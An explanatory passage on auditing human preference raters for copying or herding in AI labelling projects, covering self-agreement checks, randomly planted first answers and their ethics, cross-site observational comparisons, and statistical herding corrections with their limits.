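More agreement doesn't show whether the labels got better or worse, so some items need known answers. A loss of accuracy is harder to detect than copying. In the three-rater example, copying lowered the majority's accuracy from 89.6% to 82.4%. Even if all 400 pairs had known answers, that difference would be only about two standard errors. An audit would need about 360 such pairs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If a smaller audit finds more agreement but no significant loss of accuracy, copying may still be harmful.

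For items without a right answer, the collector can compare how often the three raters disagree. If people's preferences were as lopsided as in the example, copying half the time would reduce split votes from 48% to 28%.

An audit can also check how often raters agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, then repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first found one answer much better and 58.6% when they had found it slightly better.

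If raters judge independently and their standards don't change, they can't on average agree with one another more than they agree with themselves. Suppose one rater would choose answer A with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$. Their average agreement with themselves exceeds their agreement with each other by $(p-q)^2$, which is never negative. Agreement between raters that is well above their self-agreement on hidden repeats is a warning sign of copying. Collectors need repeats from their own project, because self-agreement depends on how close the answers are. Raters who remember their earlier choices will look more consistent than they are, which makes copying harder to spot.

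### Planted first answers

In the audit above, raters see a colleague's real answer, which is usually right. The collector can measure more directly how much a displayed answer influences raters by choosing it at random. The screen says that an earlier rater chose A for half of the test pairs, and B for the other half. Suppose A is better, and raters copy the displayed answer half the time and otherwise choose A 80% of the time. Then 90% will choose A when the screen shows A, and 40% will when it shows B. The difference of 50 percentage points equals the rate of copying.

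Testing raters by showing them planted false answers deceives people at work. Raters should know before they start that some displayed answers may be tests, even though the warning could make them more careful than usual. The collector should explain the test afterwards, keep the resulting labels out of the training data, and not reduce anyone's pay or standing for following a false answer. The collector should not plant answers in work where a wrong label could affect somebody's safety before anyone corrects it.

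Using real disagreements makes a test of influence less deceptive. If two raters have judged a pair blind and disagreed, the screen can show a third rater one of their judgements, chosen at random, without stating anything false. This measures influence only on contested pairs, but being swayed the wrong way probably matters most there.

### Auditing records that already exist

Sometimes the ratings have already been collected without randomisation. Lederrey and West (2018) note in *When Sheep Shop* that randomised experiments on working sites carry business and ethical risks, because assigning random ratings to products may harm those products. They instead compared ratings of the same beers on two websites, BeerAdvocate and RateBeer, which together had more than 15 million ratings.

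One study compared ratings of the same beers on two sites. It selected beers whose first rating was among the top 15% of first ratings on one site and among the bottom 15% on the other, and balanced the sample so that each site had the high first rating equally often. Because the beer was the same on both sites, a difference in its quality couldn't explain a gap in later ratings. The second rating was on average half a standard deviation higher where the first had been very high than where it had been very low, and the effect was still noticeable after 20 or more ratings.

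The method works only if chance determines which site gives the high first rating. If American drinkers liked a certain style more and mostly used BeerAdvocate, both the first and later ratings of that style would be higher there even without herding. Lederrey and West checked for such differences before attributing the effect to herding.

An AI developer could run the same comparison if two separate teams had labelled the same pairs in sequence, with earlier answers visible to later labellers. The developer would need the order of the answers within each team, which is a good reason to store the time of each answer even when nobody plans an audit.

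### Correcting herded ratings afterwards

Some researchers try to remove herding with a statistical model. *Quantifying herding effects in crowd wisdom* describes one that separates social influence from a product's inherent value. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, present another. In its simplest form, the probability that the next person gives rating $m$ is

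$$\gamma\,\beta_m+(1-\gamma)\,\alpha_m.$$

Here $\beta_m$ is the share of earlier ratings equal to $m$, and $\alpha_m$ is the share of people who would give that rating blind. The strength of herding, $\gamma$, is at least 0 (no herding) and less than 1. If 60% of people would choose answer A blind, 80% of the visible answers are A and $\gamma$ is 0.4, the next person chooses A with probability $0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.6=0.68$. The correction finds the values of $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ that make the recorded series of ratings most probable, and takes $\alpha$ as the blind opinion.

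Xie and colleagues had to assume a single herding strength for all ratings of an item. If each rating has its own strength, the best fit sets every one to 0 or 1 regardless of the data, which makes the estimates meaningless. The model also can't distinguish a weak tendency to follow others from a strong one offset by helpful written reviews, because both produce the same ratings.

They tested the method on ratings they simulated with the same model. With thousands of ratings, its error was about 10% for the blind opinion and 20% for the strength of herding. They then applied it to 284 Amazon products and 111 TripAdvisor hotels with at least 2,000 ratings each, and estimated average herding strengths of 0.37 and 0.42, respectively. But nobody had collected blind ratings of these products and hotels, so the estimates can't be checked.

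The researchers also used a related model to predict each item's last 25 ratings on four sites. In their basic comparison, it beat an earlier herding model on all four, but a model that also allows for contrast effects did better on two. The later ratings can also be affected by herding, so a model could predict them well and still be wrong about how people would have rated the items without seeing earlier ratings.

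With three raters per item, collecting more items may not reveal whether raters influenced one another. In one hypothetical collection, every pair of answers is a toss-up, but the second rater copies the first a third of the time, and the third copies one of the two earlier answers, picked at random, half the time. In another, everyone answers blind, and the share of people who prefer A varies across pairs, spread evenly between 0 and 100%. In both, the first two raters agree on two thirds of the pairs and all three agree on half. Each possible sequence of three answers is as common in one collection as in the other, so no statistical method can tell them apart from the answers alone. The right correction would turn every pair in the first collection into an even split, but the second collection needs no correction.

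*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that attempts to remove anchoring from ratings after they were collected were "very problematic", most likely because the effect differs between users and items. The paper recommends preventing the bias when people give their ratings, and its laboratory experiments found that some screen designs reduce it more than others. A correction also estimates only the overall split of opinion, not what a particular rater would have answered. Developers need those individual answers if they want to train on them or learn which raters disagree.
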